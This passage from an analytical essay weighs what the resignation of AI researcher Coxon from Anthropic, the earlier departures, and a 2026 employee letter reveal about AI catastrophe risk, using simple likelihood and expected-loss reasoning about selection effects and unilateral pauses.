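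Insiders are better placed to report what their colleagues think. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers supported this account. Their replies largely answer the suspicion that the company's warnings are only marketing, but several people confirming that they share a belief is not independent evidence that it is true.

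#### Selection

The people who speak out are not a random sample of staff. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so the company probably attracts people who were already worried. Those who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to resign over it or write about it. But the most worried people may refuse to work at an AI company at all, and those who stay have a financial reason to think the work is acceptable.

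In a large industry, at least one resignation would be likely whether or not the danger was real. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a 0.1% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if the danger is small, and a 0.3% chance if it is great. The chance of at least one such resignation is over 99% in both cases, so learning of one gives a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The total is more informative, because an official should expect about 5 resignations if the danger is small and 15 if it is great. He would still have to allow for researchers who resign because a colleague did.

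Coxon's warning was not the first. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) lists earlier departures, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023, Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's had more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more receptive by then, partly because of growing opposition to data centres. He also describes availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience should not affect anyone's estimate of the risk.

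A letter from July 2026 avoids some of these problems. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Most had not resigned, so the letter shows that concern extends well beyond the people who leave. But it doesn't show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign, and someone could support such tools while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

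#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed with him, and published a plan to keep building. Paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two had never disagreed about the facts.

They may agree about the danger and still disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Suppose there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 100 units. If a rival would quickly build the same systems, one company's pause might remove only a hundredth of the risk, which is worth 1 unit. An agreement among all the leading companies that removed half the risk would be worth 50. On these figures, a company that would lose more than 1 unit by stopping alone could continue its work and ask governments to slow everyone down without contradicting itself. Coxon also wants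 governments to coordinate a slowdown, including an agreement between the United States and China.

The companies have an interest in believing that a pause by only one of them would achieve nothing, so an official should check that forecast as carefully as any estimate of the danger. The official could ask how far behind the nearest rival is, and whether one company's pause would make an agreement among the others more likely. Coxon told Axios that the fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive. If Coxon is right, a pause by one company would remove more of the risk than its managers assume.
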